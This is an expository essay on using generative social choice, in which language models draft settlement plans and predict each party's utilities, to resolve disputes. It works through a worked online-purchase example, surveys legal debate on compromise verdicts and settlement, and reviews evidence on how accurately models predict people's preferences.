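# Generative social choice for dispute resolution: compromise plans in place of yes-or-no verdicts

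## What a verdict leaves out, and how a language model could propose alternatives

Generative social choice combines voting theory with language models, the kind of software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to make group decisions. The model drafts options that nobody had proposed and predicts how each person would rate them, and a rule with a provable guarantee then chooses among the drafts. Researchers devised the method for surveys of public opinion. Its use in legal disputes, where two people would get a compromise plan instead of a ruling for one of them, is still a proposal. There is evidence for several of the parts it would need, but researchers tested those parts separately, and often on material unrelated to law.

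### Ways of ending a dispute

*Grievances, Claims, and Disputes* (Miller and Sarat, 1981) defines a dispute more narrowly than an everyday quarrel. Someone has a grievance when she believes she has a right to something that another person controls. She makes a claim when she asks for it, and a dispute exists once the other person rejects all or part of the claim. Offering to split a cost that she wanted covered in full therefore also starts a dispute. A dispute is a civil legal dispute when it concerns something a court could grant or deny, and many quarrels do not.

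The parties to a dispute can negotiate on their own or bring in a third person. Department of Justice Canada's *Dispute Resolution Reference Guide* orders the main procedures by how much authority the third person has, from negotiation through mediation and arbitration to adjudication. Public.Law's *adjudication* page reproduces the Canadian government's definition of adjudication, in which the parties present their cases to a neutral third party, such as a judge, who makes a binding decision. WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, offers both arbitration and mediation. It defines arbitration as a procedure in which the parties agree to submit their dispute to one or more arbitrators, who make a final decision based on the parties' rights and obligations. In mediation, a neutral person helps the parties reach a settlement based on their interests but cannot impose one.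 Any settlement they reach has the force of a contract.

A person either has a right or lacks it, so a decision about rights tends to come out as yes or no. A ruling that can only grant or deny the claim is a binary verdict. Miller and Sarat mention the common view that courts make all-or-nothing decisions, which vindicate one party and blame the other, and that people who must keep dealing with each other therefore tend to avoid court. The American Arbitration Association's *AI in the Mediation Room*, a June 2026 article about construction disputes, lists the outcome of litigation as "binary win/loss" and describes mediation as expanding the available outcomes. The association provides mediation, so the contrast favors its own service. Judges do sometimes award part of a sum, but even then they divide only what the claim put before the court.

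Mediators already have a way to propose a complete settlement, called a mediator's proposal. When talks stall, a mediator may draft terms and ask each party, in confidence, to accept or decline them. The SDNY Mediator Advisory Committee's *SDNY Mediator Tip Sheet* (2022), which advises mediators at the federal trial court in Manhattan, gives the rules. If everyone accepts, there is a deal. If anyone declines, all parties hear only that there is no deal, so a party who said yes has not weakened her position for the next round. The committee wants mediators to save the proposal for the very end, because mediation is meant to let the parties craft the outcome themselves. JAMS's *Understanding and Presenting a Mediator's Proposal*, guidance for lawyers from a private mediation provider, describes the proposal as only the mediator's best estimate of where the case might settle. Clients sometimes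 mistake it for a judgment on the case.

A compromise plan that a language model helped write could reach the parties in this form. Each party would then face the question that the SDNY Mediator Advisory Committee treats as central to the procedure: is it better to settle on these terms now, or to litigate for months or years with the uncertainty that brings?

### The jersey dispute

For example, a buyer orders a basketball jersey online for a sick nephew and says the wrong one arrived. The seller answers that the listing was accurate and that all sales are final. Each has posted a bad review of the other. They can argue about the refund (full, half or none), whether either review comes down, and who apologises.

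The scenario comes from Hale, Rakshit and colleagues (2025), in *KODIS*, who had thousands of people around the world act it out in pairs over text chat. Before the chat, each participant divided 100 points among four goals according to how much each goal mattered. The points give every outcome a utility, a number for how much a party values it. For each party,

U = Σ w × ℓ

where w is the weight the party put on an issue and ℓ is how far the outcome satisfies the party on that issue, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (fully). The sum runs over the four issues.

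| Goal | Buyer's weight | Seller's weight |
|---|---|---|
| Refund (buyer wants it, seller wants to avoid it) | 57 | 39 |
| Other side's review withdrawn | 16 | 30 |
| Own review kept | 14 | 16 |
| Apology received | 13 | 15 |

These weights are averages of what people chose in a later experiment with the same scenario, reported in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026). The seller's figures are rounded. The standard deviation of the sellers' weight on the refund was about 20 points, so many sellers cared far more or far less about the money than the seller in the table.

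The example also assumes that a half refund gives each side half of its weight on the refund, and that giving an apology does not lower a side's score. Both studies scored half refunds this way, and apologies too, because participants could put points on receiving an apology but not on withholding one. Real people, however, often hate to apologise. In a dialogue that Hale and Gratch print, the buyer rules out any apology unless the seller admits a mistake.

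A plan is a complete proposed settlement covering what each party does, pays or gives up. Three refund levels, two outcomes for each of the two reviews and four combinations of apologies make 48 possible plans. If neither party minds apologising, adding a missing apology raises somebody's score and lowers nobody's, so only the twelve plans in which both parties apologise need to be considered.

| Plan | Refund | Reviews | Buyer | Seller |
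|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | Full | Both kept | 84 | 31 |
| P2 | Full | Only the seller's withdrawn | 100 | 15 |
| P3 | Full | Only the buyer's withdrawn | 70 | 61 |
| P4 | Full | Both withdrawn | 86 | 45 |
| P5 | Half | Both kept | 55.5 | 50.5 |
| P6 | Half | Only the seller's withdrawn | 71.5 | 34.5 |
| P7 | Half | Only the buyer's withdrawn | 41.5 | 80.5 |
| P8 | Half | Both withdrawn | 57.5 | 64.5 |
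| P9 | None | Both kept | 27 | 70 |
| P10 | None | Only the seller's withdrawn | 43 | 54 |
| P11 | None | Only the buyer's withdrawn | 13 | 100 |
| P12 | None | Both withdrawn | 29 | 84 |

Suppose the two go to court and the judge decides only the refund, which is a fair approximation for a small claim. California Courts' *Check you have a case for small claims* gives the example of a person whose former partner will not return a barbecue grill. The judge can order the partner to pay what a comparable grill costs, but cannot order the partner to hand the grill over. People who want an order to do something, or to stop doing it, may need a regular civil court. So in the jersey case both reviews stay up and nobody apologises. If the buyer wins, the buyer scores 57 for the refund and 14 for the surviving review, and the seller scores 16, so the result is (71, 16). If the seller wins, the result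 is (14, 55).

At even odds the average is (42.5, 35.5). This pair is the disagreement point, which is what each party expects to get if they accept no plan. It was not part of the experiments, where walking away brought a small fixed bonus or nothing. It leaves out legal fees, delay and any dislike of gambling, all of which would make going to court look worse.

P3 gives (70, 61), which beats the average verdict by 27.5 points for the buyer and 25.5 for the seller. Each comparison uses only one party's scores, so it does not matter whether a point is worth the same to the buyer and the seller.

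Suppose the buyer wins in court, which gives (71, 16). If the buyer then takes down the bad review, the buyer loses 14 points and the seller gains 30. Mutual apologies add 13 points for the buyer and 15 for the seller, which gives P3, at (70, 61). The buyer ends up one point below an outright victory, and the seller does better than by winning the case, because a win in court would have saved the money but left the review standing. This comparison doesn't depend much on the assumption of even odds. If p is the chance that the judge orders the refund, the buyer expects 14 + 57p from the court and the seller expects 55 − 39p. P3 is better for the seller at any p, and better for the buyer unless p is above about 98 per cent. Even if both were overconfident and each believed they had a 90 per cent chance of winning, the buyer would expect only 65.3 from the court and the seller only 51.1.

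P4, P5, P8 and P10 also beat the average verdict for both sides, and choosing fairly among such plans is a separate problem. P3 also raises a legal question. No specific US rule bars a business from compensating a customer who removes a review, as the National Law Review explains, but paying to remove a truthful negative review may still break federal consumer law. The two sides disagree about whether the buyer's review is truthful, and P3 leaves that undecided.

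Two sides in a dispute can fail to find a plan that would suit them both. About 18 per cent of the *KODIS* dialogues ended with someone walking out, against 3.5 per cent in a similar exercise about making a deal, even though an agreement could earn a participant up to $3 and a walk-out paid only 70 cents. Hale and colleagues attribute the gap to anger and entrenched positions. People making a deal look ahead to a possible gain and can usually find another partner, whereas people in a dispute already have a relationship that went wrong and often try to overpower each other with appeals to justice or threats to sue. The participants were anonymous paid volunteers role-playing one artificial scenario, and disputes with real stakes could go differently.

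### Options nobody listed, preferences nobody asked about

A voting rule takes people's preferences over a set of options and returns a choice. Social choice theory is the mathematical study of such rules, and its results guarantee that a rule's outcome will have a particular property whatever the voters prefer. The theory normally needs the options to be specified in advance. Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) argue in *Generative Social Choice* that this requirement creates two obstacles whenever a question is open-ended, and that language models can remove both.

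One obstacle is that people can choose only among options someone has foreseen. As Fish and colleagues describe the 2016 Brexit referendum, voters could keep the status quo or make a clean break with the European Union. An intermediate arrangement might have had much wider support, but it was not on the ballot. Methods that generate options do not have this limit, and *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, a 2025 paper on writing consensus statements, treats this as the defining difference between them and older methods.

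The twelve jersey plans have a mild form of the Brexit problem. They are easy to list by hand only because the experimenters fixed the four issues beforehand. When Hale and Gratch let a language model mediate, it suggested plans that were not among the twelve. The buyer could send the jersey back for a full refund and pay the return postage, or apologise in exchange for a 20 per cent store credit and the removal of the seller's review. The American Arbitration Association expects language models to help parties in construction disputes think of revised schedules, longer warranties or changes to the scope of the work.

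According to the article, caution is needed because a language model predicts text from statistical patterns and can omit a critical detail or produce something plausible but false, so a mediator has to check every output against the record. Present practice also falls short of the full method. In the case the association showcases, a $34 million claim over three highway contracts that settled for $20 million, the mediator used AI to sort through 60,000 pages and prepare questions for each side. The article does not report that the software drafted the settlement.

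The other obstacle is that voters usually express their preferences by ranking or rating the options in front of them, and they can't rate an option that doesn't exist yet. The buyer in the example put no points on store credit, so someone has to infer how the buyer would feel about a store-credit plan from what the buyer did say before judging whether the plan is worth proposing. A language model can attempt this inference when people explain their opinions, values and reasons in ordinary prose, and it can then stand in for them when a new option comes up.

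### Prove first, then measure

Social choice theory relies on proofs, but hardly anyone can prove anything about what a language model will output. Fish and colleagues therefore first assume that the model is an oracle, a source that answers certain kinds of question perfectly, and prove what a decision process could guarantee with such answers. They then measure how close a real model comes to this ideal.

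Their process relies on two kinds of question. A discriminative query names a person and an option, and the answer is that person's utility for the option. A generative query names a group and a number r, and the answer is a new option, chosen from all possible ones so that the r-th highest utility in the group is as large as it can be. When r equals the size of the group, the r-th highest utility is the lowest one, and the query looks for the option that is best for whoever it serves worst. When r is 1, it looks for the option that pleases some single member most. Restricted to the table above, a perfect query for the buyer and seller with r = 2 would return P3, where the lower score is 61, and with r = 1 it would return P2 or P11, where one party gets everything. (The first answer does assume that the two parties' points are comparable.)

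Fish and colleagues prove that, given perfect answers to both kinds of query, a process that builds a list of statements one at a time will represent every sufficiently large and united group. The guarantee covers every statement that anyone could write, not only those already written.

The test used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and the views of 100 US residents on abortion policy. Each participant answered questions in free text and rated five sample statements on a seven-point scale. The model received each participant's answers and four of their ratings, and predicted the fifth with an average error of 0.93 points.

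Generating statements was harder. A single prompt did not work, partly because the output hardly changed with r. The model was poor at identifying people who could agree with one another, but good at writing a statement for a group that had already been chosen. The researchers therefore used a clustering algorithm to choose the groups and the model to write the statements. A two-party dispute may be easier because both parties have to accept the plan, so there is no group to choose.

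The proof holds for any model that answers the queries well, so it becomes more useful as models improve. The measurements, however, cover only one model and one topic. An error of less than one point on statements about abortion is weak evidence that a model can predict how much money a seller would give up to get rid of a bad review. Anyone who wanted to use the method for disputes would have to repeat the measurements on compromise plans.

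Fish and colleagues designed generative social choice for public opinion rather than lawsuits, and the field has largely kept to that use. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) reports tests on abortion, the Electoral College and healthcare, and *The New Mathematics of Democracy* (2026) presents the method as a way to represent the participants in a public consultation. Survey respondents give nothing up by agreeing with a statement, and they have no court case to fall back on if it disappoints them. A list of five statements can also include opposite views, whereas a dispute has to end in one plan that both people will carry out.

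For high-stakes uses, Fish and colleagues recommend a final vote in which participants compare the model's statements with ones that people wrote, so that a bad prediction cannot decide the matter unnoticed. Disputes have an advantage here, because a mediator's proposal already includes a similar check. If the model has misjudged the seller, the seller can reject the plan and still go to court. The check is limited, though, because acceptance by both sides shows only that each prefers the plan to litigation. They might have preferred another plan that the model never wrote.

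## When a compromise may replace a ruling

If the buyer and the seller in the jersey dispute both accept P3, nobody decides whether the seller sent the wrong jersey. Both may be content with that, but the seller's next customer might want to know, and so might a judge looking for a precedent in a similar case.

Besides ending a dispute, a judge or jury finds facts, using evidence that each side has had a chance to challenge. If the facts support a right, the court enforces it whether or not the loser agrees. People who expect this have a reason to keep their promises and avoid injuring others. When the law was unclear, the decision can also become a precedent that guides later courts and people who want to avoid lawsuits. A court opinion published by Leagle, about a very low jury award, describes the term "compromise verdict" as somewhat oxymoronic because jurors are "not settlers or compromisers,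 but fact finders and law followers".

### Splitting the award when the evidence is even

In an ordinary civil case in a common-law country, the claimant must prove her case by a preponderance of the evidence, which means showing that it is more likely than not to be true. Spottswood (2021), in *Proof Discontinuities and Civil Settlements*, describes this rule as a step. The claimant gets nothing if confidence in her case is below 50 per cent and the full award if it is above, so a small change in a juror's confidence around that point can decide the whole award.

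The law professor John Coons questioned the step in *Approaches to Court Imposed Compromise* (1964). According to Davis (2004) in *Expected Value Arbitration*, Coons proposed that a judge who finds the two sides equally convincing should split the award fifty-fifty. Under the usual rule, the defendant wins a tie because the claimant carries the burden of proof. Coons thought an even split was a better response to equal doubt, whether about the facts or the law. The title of his later essay, *Compromise as Precise Justice*, reflects his view that half can be the right answer when neither side has the better claim to the whole.

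Courts occasionally order a compromise instead of picking a winner. In 2001, two baseball fans claimed the ball from Barry Bonds's 73rd home run of the season. One had it in his glove for an instant before a crowd knocked him down, and the other picked it up. In *Popov v. Hayashi* (2002), a San Francisco judge could not tell whether the first fan would have held on, so he ruled that their claims were equal and ordered them to sell the ball and split the money. *Of Equal Wrongs and Half Rights* recommends equal division for disputed windfalls, meaning gains or losses that nobody could sensibly have worked to cause, prevent or allocate beforehand. It also rejects the standard worry that letting judges split awards would worsen their incentives. Windfalls are an easy case, though, because there is no careless or dishonest behaviour to discourage.

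*A Compromise Approach to Compromise Verdicts* (Abramowicz, 2001) proposes mixed verdicts for close cases, not just exact ties. The court would give all or nothing when it is fairly sure either way and a partial award when the evidence is close. *Continuous Burdens of Proof* (Spottswood, 2021) describes a smoother version, in which the award rises with the court's confidence in the claim along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, quickly through the middle, and slowly again near certainty.

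### Two ways to measure a mistake

Suppose a claim for 100 has a 60 per cent chance of being valid, and no more evidence will turn up. The correct award is 100 if the claim is valid and 0 if it isn't.

Under the preponderance rule, the court awards 100. This award is right six times in ten and 100 too high the other four, so the expected error is 0.4 × 100 = 40. An award of 60 is 40 too low if the claim is valid and 60 too high if it isn't. Its expected error is 0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 60 = 48, so by this measure the compromise is worse.

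Squaring the errors before averaging them reverses the order. The all-or-nothing ruling has an average squared error of 0.4 × 100² = 4,000, while the award of 60 has an average of 0.6 × 40² + 0.4 × 60² = 2,400.

| Chance that the claim is valid | Expected error: ruling / proportional award | Expected squared error: ruling / proportional award |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 / 50 | 5,000 / 2,500 |
| 60% | 40 / 48 | 4,000 / 2,400 |
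| 90% | 10 / 18 | 1,000 / 900 |

The plain average treats every unit that goes to the wrong party as equally bad, so one error of 100 counts the same as two errors of 50. With squaring, it counts the same as four. A person who could lose a home has good reason to square the errors, but an insurer that handles thousands of claims has little. Spottswood compares proportional awards to insurance because they spread the errors over more people. Both measures treat paying too much and paying too little as equally serious, and both ignore how people will behave once they know the rule.

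The top row is Coons's case, where the split leaves the plain error unchanged and halves the squared error. In the bottom row, the compromise nearly doubles the plain error and reduces the squared error only slightly, which fits Abramowicz's view that clear cases should stay all-or-nothing. A third measure could count only how often the court gets the award wrong. The award of 60 does very badly on that measure because it is never correct. Pardo and a co-author use a measure closer to this one, and show that the preponderance rule minimises the largest probability of error that either party faces.

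These figures concern the chance that a claim is valid, not the chance that it wins. If every judge saw the same evidence and put the chance of validity at 60 per cent, every judge would award 100, so the expected verdict would be 100. Davis's proposal uses the chance of winning. The parties would ask an arbitrator to award the average of the likely trial outcomes, so a driver with an even chance of persuading a court to give her $100,000 would receive $50,000. Davis argues that this produces the same average error as trials while avoiding the largest errors. If six courts in ten would uphold a valid claim for 100, trials miss by 100 four times in ten, an average error of 40, while an award of 60 misses by 40 every time.

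### Who knows what happened

The effect on behaviour depends on what the parties know. Pelled (2021), in *All-or-Nothing, or Something*, gives the example of a physician who negligently misses an early tumour in a patient who would have had a 30 per cent chance of survival with a prompt diagnosis. Under the preponderance rule the physician pays nothing, because the patient would probably have died anyway, and a physician whose mistakes always fall into this range never pays. If the chance were 70 per cent, she would pay in full every time, even for the patients whom nobody could have saved. Proportional liability, which multiplies the damages by the probability that the claimant is right, would charge her 30 per cent of the harm in each case where the chance was 30 per cent, which on average is the harm she caused.

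Nobody in this example knows what would have happened, so nobody can lie about it. Pelled concludes that proportional liability always gives better incentives than an all-or-nothing rule when the court and both parties share the same uncertainty. The conclusion reverses when both parties know the truth and only the court doesn't, as when twin sisters each claim to be the mother of the same child. If a true story is easier to prove than an invented one, an all-or-nothing rule rewards the truth, whereas a proportional rule partly rewards even a weak lie. When only one party knows the truth, Pelled finds that either rule can give better incentives.

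Other economists are more favorable to the existing preponderance rule. Demougin and Fluet (2006) show in *Preponderance of Evidence* that, in their model, the rule gives people the strongest possible incentive to take care, even when the two sides have unequal access to evidence. In simulations by De Mot and Miceli, all-or-nothing damages led to higher expected judgments than proportionate damages against careless defendants, and lower ones against defendants who had taken more than enough care. Pelled also defends the rule on moral grounds. If private law exists to make wrongdoers repair the wrongs they did, as the theory of corrective justice holds, then efficiency is irrelevant. Pelled would apply the rule even where courts now give partial awards.

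In the jersey dispute, the seller probably knows what was shipped, and the buyer knows what arrived. If the seller knowingly shipped a cheap copy, regularly settling such cases for half refunds would reduce what sellers lose by cheating. Deterrence matters much less if the two simply read an ambiguous listing differently.

### Partial awards in existing law

Courts already give outcomes between a full win and a full loss. In the most familiar case, comparative fault, a driver whom the jury finds 30 per cent responsible for a crash recovers 70 per cent of her losses, although some US states give her nothing if her share of the fault is large enough. The jury divides responsibility after deciding what happened, so the reduction doesn't reflect doubt about the facts.

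Proportional liability, by contrast, is a response to doubt. In several jurisdictions it takes the form of the lost-chance doctrine, under which the family of Pelled's patient could recover 30 per cent of the damages. Courts also apply it, less visibly, when they estimate the future. If a negligent driver injures a five-year-old so badly that the child will never be able to work, no one can know what the child would have earned. Pelled points out that under a strict preponderance rule a court would use the median income, since the child was as likely to earn more as less. Under a proportional rule it would use the mean, as courts tend to do now. This difference corresponds to the two measures of error discussed earlier, because the median minimises the expected absolute error and the mean minimises the expected squared error.

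In *Stepwise Liability*, Lavie suggests, as a thought experiment, a version in which judges would not have to announce probabilities. A claimant could stop litigating and collect, say, 20 per cent of the damages after surviving a motion to dismiss, or 35 per cent after surviving summary judgment, the last main hurdle before trial.

All of these rules divide a sum of money, so none of them could produce P3, with its apologies and its withdrawn review.

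### Do arbitrators meet in the middle?

An arbitrator who can name any figure is free to compromise, and lawyers often suspect arbitrators of taking the midpoint between the two sides' demands. If they did, each side would gain by exaggerating. A worker facing an offer of 40 would get 50 by asking for 60, and 70 by asking for 100.

In final-offer arbitration, each side submits one figure and the arbitrator must pick one of the two, so splitting the difference is not an option. The economist Carl Stevens proposed the idea for labour disputes in 1966, and Major League Baseball has used it for players' salaries since the 1970s. Suppose the arbitrator thinks 60 is fair and picks whichever figure is closer. A demand of 100 then loses to an offer of 40, but a demand of 75 beats it. Both sides therefore have a reason to be moderate, but the arbitrator cannot award 60. If the offers are packages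 covering several issues, the arbitrator may have to accept a bad term to get the good ones.

The evidence on splitting is mixed, and much of it comes from wage disputes. David Bloom's *Empirical Models of Arbitrator Behavior under Conventional Arbitration* (1986) found that awards tended to fall between the two final offers, with almost no evidence that the facts of the case also affected them, though much of the variation remained unexplained. Henry Farber's earlier *Splitting-the-Difference in Interest Arbitration* (1981) showed that this pattern need not mean arbitrators are splitting the difference. If both sides guess what the arbitrator thinks is fair and place their offers on either side of it, the award lands in the middle even when the arbitrator ignores the offers.

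A researcher has to control both the facts and the offers to tell the two explanations apart. Farber and Max Bazerman did this in *The General Basis of Arbitrator Behavior* (1986) by giving practising arbitrators 25 hypothetical cases. Both the facts and the offers influenced the awards, but the offers counted for less the further apart they were. Extreme demands therefore influence awards less than they would if arbitrators simply chose the midpoint. The suspicion looks weaker still in commercial cases. Stephanie Keer and Richard Naimark studied international business arbitrations in 2001 and found that most awards clearly favoured one side.

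People who expect a split may still make larger demands, whether or not one comes. In laboratory experiments that William Notz and Frederick Starke ran around 1980, bargainers who expected final-offer arbitration finished closer together than those who expected an arbitrator free to compromise. But when Orley Ashenfelter and colleagues compared the two systems in 1992, disputes were at least as common under final-offer arbitration. Their simulated arbitrator ignored the offers when it could name any figure, though, so the experiment is weak evidence about people who expect a split. Together, the studies give a reason to base compromise plans on what each party values and to keep opening demands out of the calculation as far as possible.

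### Fuller's spider web

Lon Fuller, a legal philosopher at Harvard, had a reason other than doubt for keeping some disputes out of court. In *The Forms and Limits of Adjudication* (1978), he defined adjudication as a process in which people take part by presenting proofs and reasoned arguments for a decision in their favour. This works when a judge can decide the questions more or less one at a time, but it works badly for what Fuller called polycentric problems, in which each choice changes the right answer to the others. He compared them to a spider web, where pulling one strand shifts the tension in all the rest.

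Fuller's example of a polycentric problem was a will that left a collection of paintings to two museums in equal shares, without saying which museum should get which. Whether one museum should have a particular Renoir depends on what else it receives, so neither side can sensibly argue for one painting at a time. Fuller expected that a judge who took on a problem like this would make a decision with unforeseen effects, start consulting outsiders and guessing at facts, or redefine the problem as one that a court could answer. He regarded polycentricity as a matter of degree, and nearly every case has a little of it.

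Mediation has no such trouble with packages, but Fuller did not consider this its main strength. In *Mediation: Its Forms and Functions* (1971), he wrote that its central quality was its capacity to reorient the parties toward each other by helping them reach a new and shared view of their relationship. He had in mind people who have to keep dealing with one another, such as an employer and a union. He thought mediation was out of place where the job was to enforce a settled rule. A language model that writes a good plan would help with the interconnected issues that Fuller compared to a spider web, but the parties might still dislike each other as much as before.

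### Fiss's case against settlement

The best-known attack on settlement is Owen Fiss's *Against Settlement* (1984). Fiss compares settlement to plea bargaining and says that society should neither encourage nor praise it. He rejects the view of a lawsuit as a quarrel between two neighbours of roughly equal strength.

Many lawsuits are between unequal parties, such as an injured worker and a large corporation. Fiss describes how differences in wealth then affect the settlement. The poorer side may lack the information to predict the verdict, may need the payment immediately, or may be unable to afford a trial. Settling doesn't save a poor claimant the cost of litigation either, because the defendant can estimate that cost and subtract it from the offer. If the expected verdict is 60 and a trial would cost the claimant 20, an offer of 41 leaves her better off than the 40 she could expect from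 going to court. By the standard of the jersey example, a plan that gave her 41 would be an improvement for both sides, but it would still be unfair because the baseline it improves on is unfair.

Fiss concedes that wealth distorts court judgments too, but a judge can try to counter this, for example by asking questions or calling witnesses. Courts also aim for judgments that don't depend on the parties' wealth, whereas in bargaining inequality is accepted as part of the process.

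Consent is also a problem because many parties are organisations or groups. A chief executive may settle to keep embarrassing facts from the shareholders. Some groups, such as prisoners or everyone who bought a certain food processor over ten years, have no procedure for agreeing to anything. Fiss says that a judge who approves a settlement for such a group compares it with an imagined verdict, after a hearing in which both sides want the deal to go through. A language model's prediction of what the absent members would accept wouldn't supply their consent.

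Some cases also continue for decades after the court's first order. In a case against American meat packers, a judge in 1960 had to decide whether a danger from 1920 had faded. The parties had settled in 1920, so no court had ever established what the danger was.

Fiss's deepest objection to settlement is that it keeps judges from doing their job as public officials, which is to interpret the values in constitutions and statutes and make reality conform to them. The parties to a school desegregation suit, for example, might settle and leave the schools racially unequal. In his view, society then gets less than it appears to get and does not know what it has given up.

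Several replies dispute how far Fiss's argument against settlement reaches. Few people defend settlement as indiscriminately as he suggests. According to *Three Things To Be Against* (2010), some readers mistake Carrie Menkel-Meadow, a prominent scholar of dispute resolution, for an evangelist, when her support is nuanced and conditional. Issacharoff and Klonoff, in *The Public Value of Settlement*, argue that settlement can serve the public as well as the parties. Prescott and Spier (2015), in *A Comprehensive Theory of Civil Settlement*, call the choice between trial and settlement a false one. Parties can, for instance, agree on a minimum and a maximum payment and then let a jury decide the case within those limits.

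Spottswood cites a study of US state courts in which trials resolved only 3.5 per cent of the cases, so most people who turned down a plan would end up with another settlement or a dismissal, not the public judgment that Fiss has in mind. This is a good answer for ordinary claims but a poor one for the desegregation suits, since Fiss's point is that a few cases matter far more than the rest. The replies also leave open how to judge agreements that end a conflict but are lopsided or compromise the parties' moral principles, which Luban (1985), in *Bargaining and Compromise*, identifies as the underlying problem.

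### Sorting disputes

Fiss considers a two-track system, with some cases marked for settlement and others for judgment, and doubts that it could work. He says settlements are seldom objectionable because of the subject of the suit, and more often because of the parties' wealth or the need for an authoritative reading of the law, which are hard to identify in advance. A usable test would therefore have to look at the particular parties, and somebody would have to apply it again when new facts came out. A rough test can be drawn from the arguments above, but nobody has tried it in practice.

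A dispute needs a ruling if people outside it need the answer, because the law is unclear, the same conduct is hurting others, or a public right is at stake. The parties can't be relied on to point this out, since they would bear the burden of setting a precedent that mostly benefits strangers, so a judge or other neutral has to ask whether outsiders need a ruling. A dispute also needs a ruling, or at least a judge's close review of any deal, if one side is in no position to refuse a bad offer or if nobody has the authority to accept a deal for the people affected.

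A compromise plan suits a dispute in which both sides could realistically walk away and the outcome matters mainly to them. It helps most when the dispute involves several linked issues that the parties value differently, or when the parties will have to keep dealing with each other. The case for a plan is stronger when there is honest doubt about who is right and that doubt is fairly even. If one side knows it did wrong and hopes a compromise will reduce the consequences, the case is much weaker.

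Often only one issue fails the test, and a neutral can then rule on it and leave the rest to a plan. The jersey dispute may be like this, because paying a customer to remove a truthful review may be illegal. Suppose that a neutral decides only whether the seller sent the right jersey, that a court would follow that finding on the refund, and that a truthful review has to stay up.

If the finding favours the seller, court would give the buyer 14 points and the seller 55. The buyer's review is then wrong and can come down, and five of the twelve plans (P3, P7, P8, P9 and P12) are better than court for both. If the finding favours the buyer, court would give the buyer 71 and the seller 16, and only P1 and P6 remain. P1 includes a full refund and mutual apologies, leaves both reviews up, and scores 84 for the buyer and 31 for the seller. Both parties would prefer P4, which takes both reviews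 down and scores 86 and 45, but future customers would then never see the buyer's truthful warning.

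## Learning what each party wants

The scores for the twelve jersey plans come from numerical weights that people entered before they began to argue. A mediator in a real dispute usually has only what the parties say and write. In generative social choice, the discriminative query turns those words into a score for each plan.

A perfect query, DISC(i, α), returns exactly uᵢ(α), the utility that person i gets from option α, so DISC(seller, P3) would return 61. Real models make errors, so in *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation*, Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) call a query β-accurate if its answer is always within β of the true utility. They prove that such errors weaken their guarantee of representation by 2β, and that no algorithm can do better in the worst case. The error doubles because a model can rate a poor option β too high and a good one β too low, so an option that is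 2β worse can look just as good.

### Predicting ratings with GPT-4o

In their abortion survey, Fish and colleagues put each participant's answers, ratings of four statements, and reasons for each rating into a single prompt. They instructed GPT-4o to complete the text of a person filling out an opinion survey. The prompt ended with a fifth statement, and the model had to supply the missing rating, a digit from 0 to 6.

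A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word, part of a word or, here, a digit. The researchers averaged the possible ratings, weighted by these probabilities. If the model gives a probability of 20 per cent to a rating of 3, 50 per cent to a 4 and 30 per cent to a 5, the predicted rating is 4.1. Fractional ratings reduce ties when the process identifies who likes a statement most.

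The researchers hid each participant's five ratings one at a time and had GPT-4o predict the hidden rating, which gave 500 predictions. The average error was 0.93 points. They also checked the order of the predictions, because their process depends only on that. Among pairs with different true ratings, GPT-4o put 86.7 per cent in the right order, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. It got 83.3 per cent right when two people had rated the same statement, so it was not just separating popular statements from unpopular ones. When one person had rated two statements, it got 87.4 per cent right. This last figure is the most relevant to a mediator, who needs to know whether the seller would prefer one plan to another. The model rarely reversed two ratings that were more than one step apart, but the plans worth proposing in a dispute may well be within one step of each other.

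### Later tests

Newer tests on other questions have been less encouraging. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest. A digital twin is a language model that uses detailed information about one person to predict how that person would answer. Each twin was given a person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions. The people and their twins then took part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as how willing someone was to share an article or apply for a job.

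| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Over 500 earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| (Random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Accuracy here is 1 minus the average error as a share of the scale, so even random answers score fairly high. The correlation shows whether people who gave higher answers had twins who did too. By that measure, the 500 answers helped only a little. The twins' answers varied less than the people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes, so the twins tended towards a typical person. Switching to GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro did not help. The best correlation in any set-up was 0.232, from the older GPT-4.1.

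Earlier twins had seemed more accurate. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), which reviews this work, reports that twins built from interviews scored 0.83 on the General Social Survey, a long-running US survey. A score of 1 would mean that a twin predicts people as well as their own earlier answers do. The score fell to 0.66 on economic games, where people make decisions about money, which is closer to a dispute than answering opinion questions is.

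Simple statistics often predict people's choices as well as language models do, or better. In *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), none of four language models clearly beat a table of how people with similar demographics usually answer, which was right 58.9 per cent of the time on the General Social Survey. On the World Values Survey, the models were 14 to 22 percentage points behind such a table. In *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive* (2026), models predicted between 53 and 61 per cent of 3,982 choices between pairs of policies in Chile correctly, and a predictor that used only each proposal's popularity did better. Training on people's actual choices can help. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) describes older models that researchers had trained further on such data from Brazil. In 21 of 24 comparisons,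 these models beat the rule that left-wing people prefer Lula's proposals and right-wing people prefer Bolsonaro's.

Fish and colleagues may have got better results because their model had seen the same person's ratings and reasons on the same topic. Peng's twins had to predict answers on unrelated subjects from personality tests and pricing questions. Experiments in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* support this explanation: predictions on abortion improved as the model saw more of what each person had written, though the correlation stayed fairly low. Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia had only drug reviews and comments about a city, with no sample ratings. Two ways of prompting GPT-4o for the same utilities gave answers that correlated only weakly, so at least one of them must have been inaccurate. These results suggest that a mediator would do better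 to ask the parties about the dispute than to build a general profile of them.

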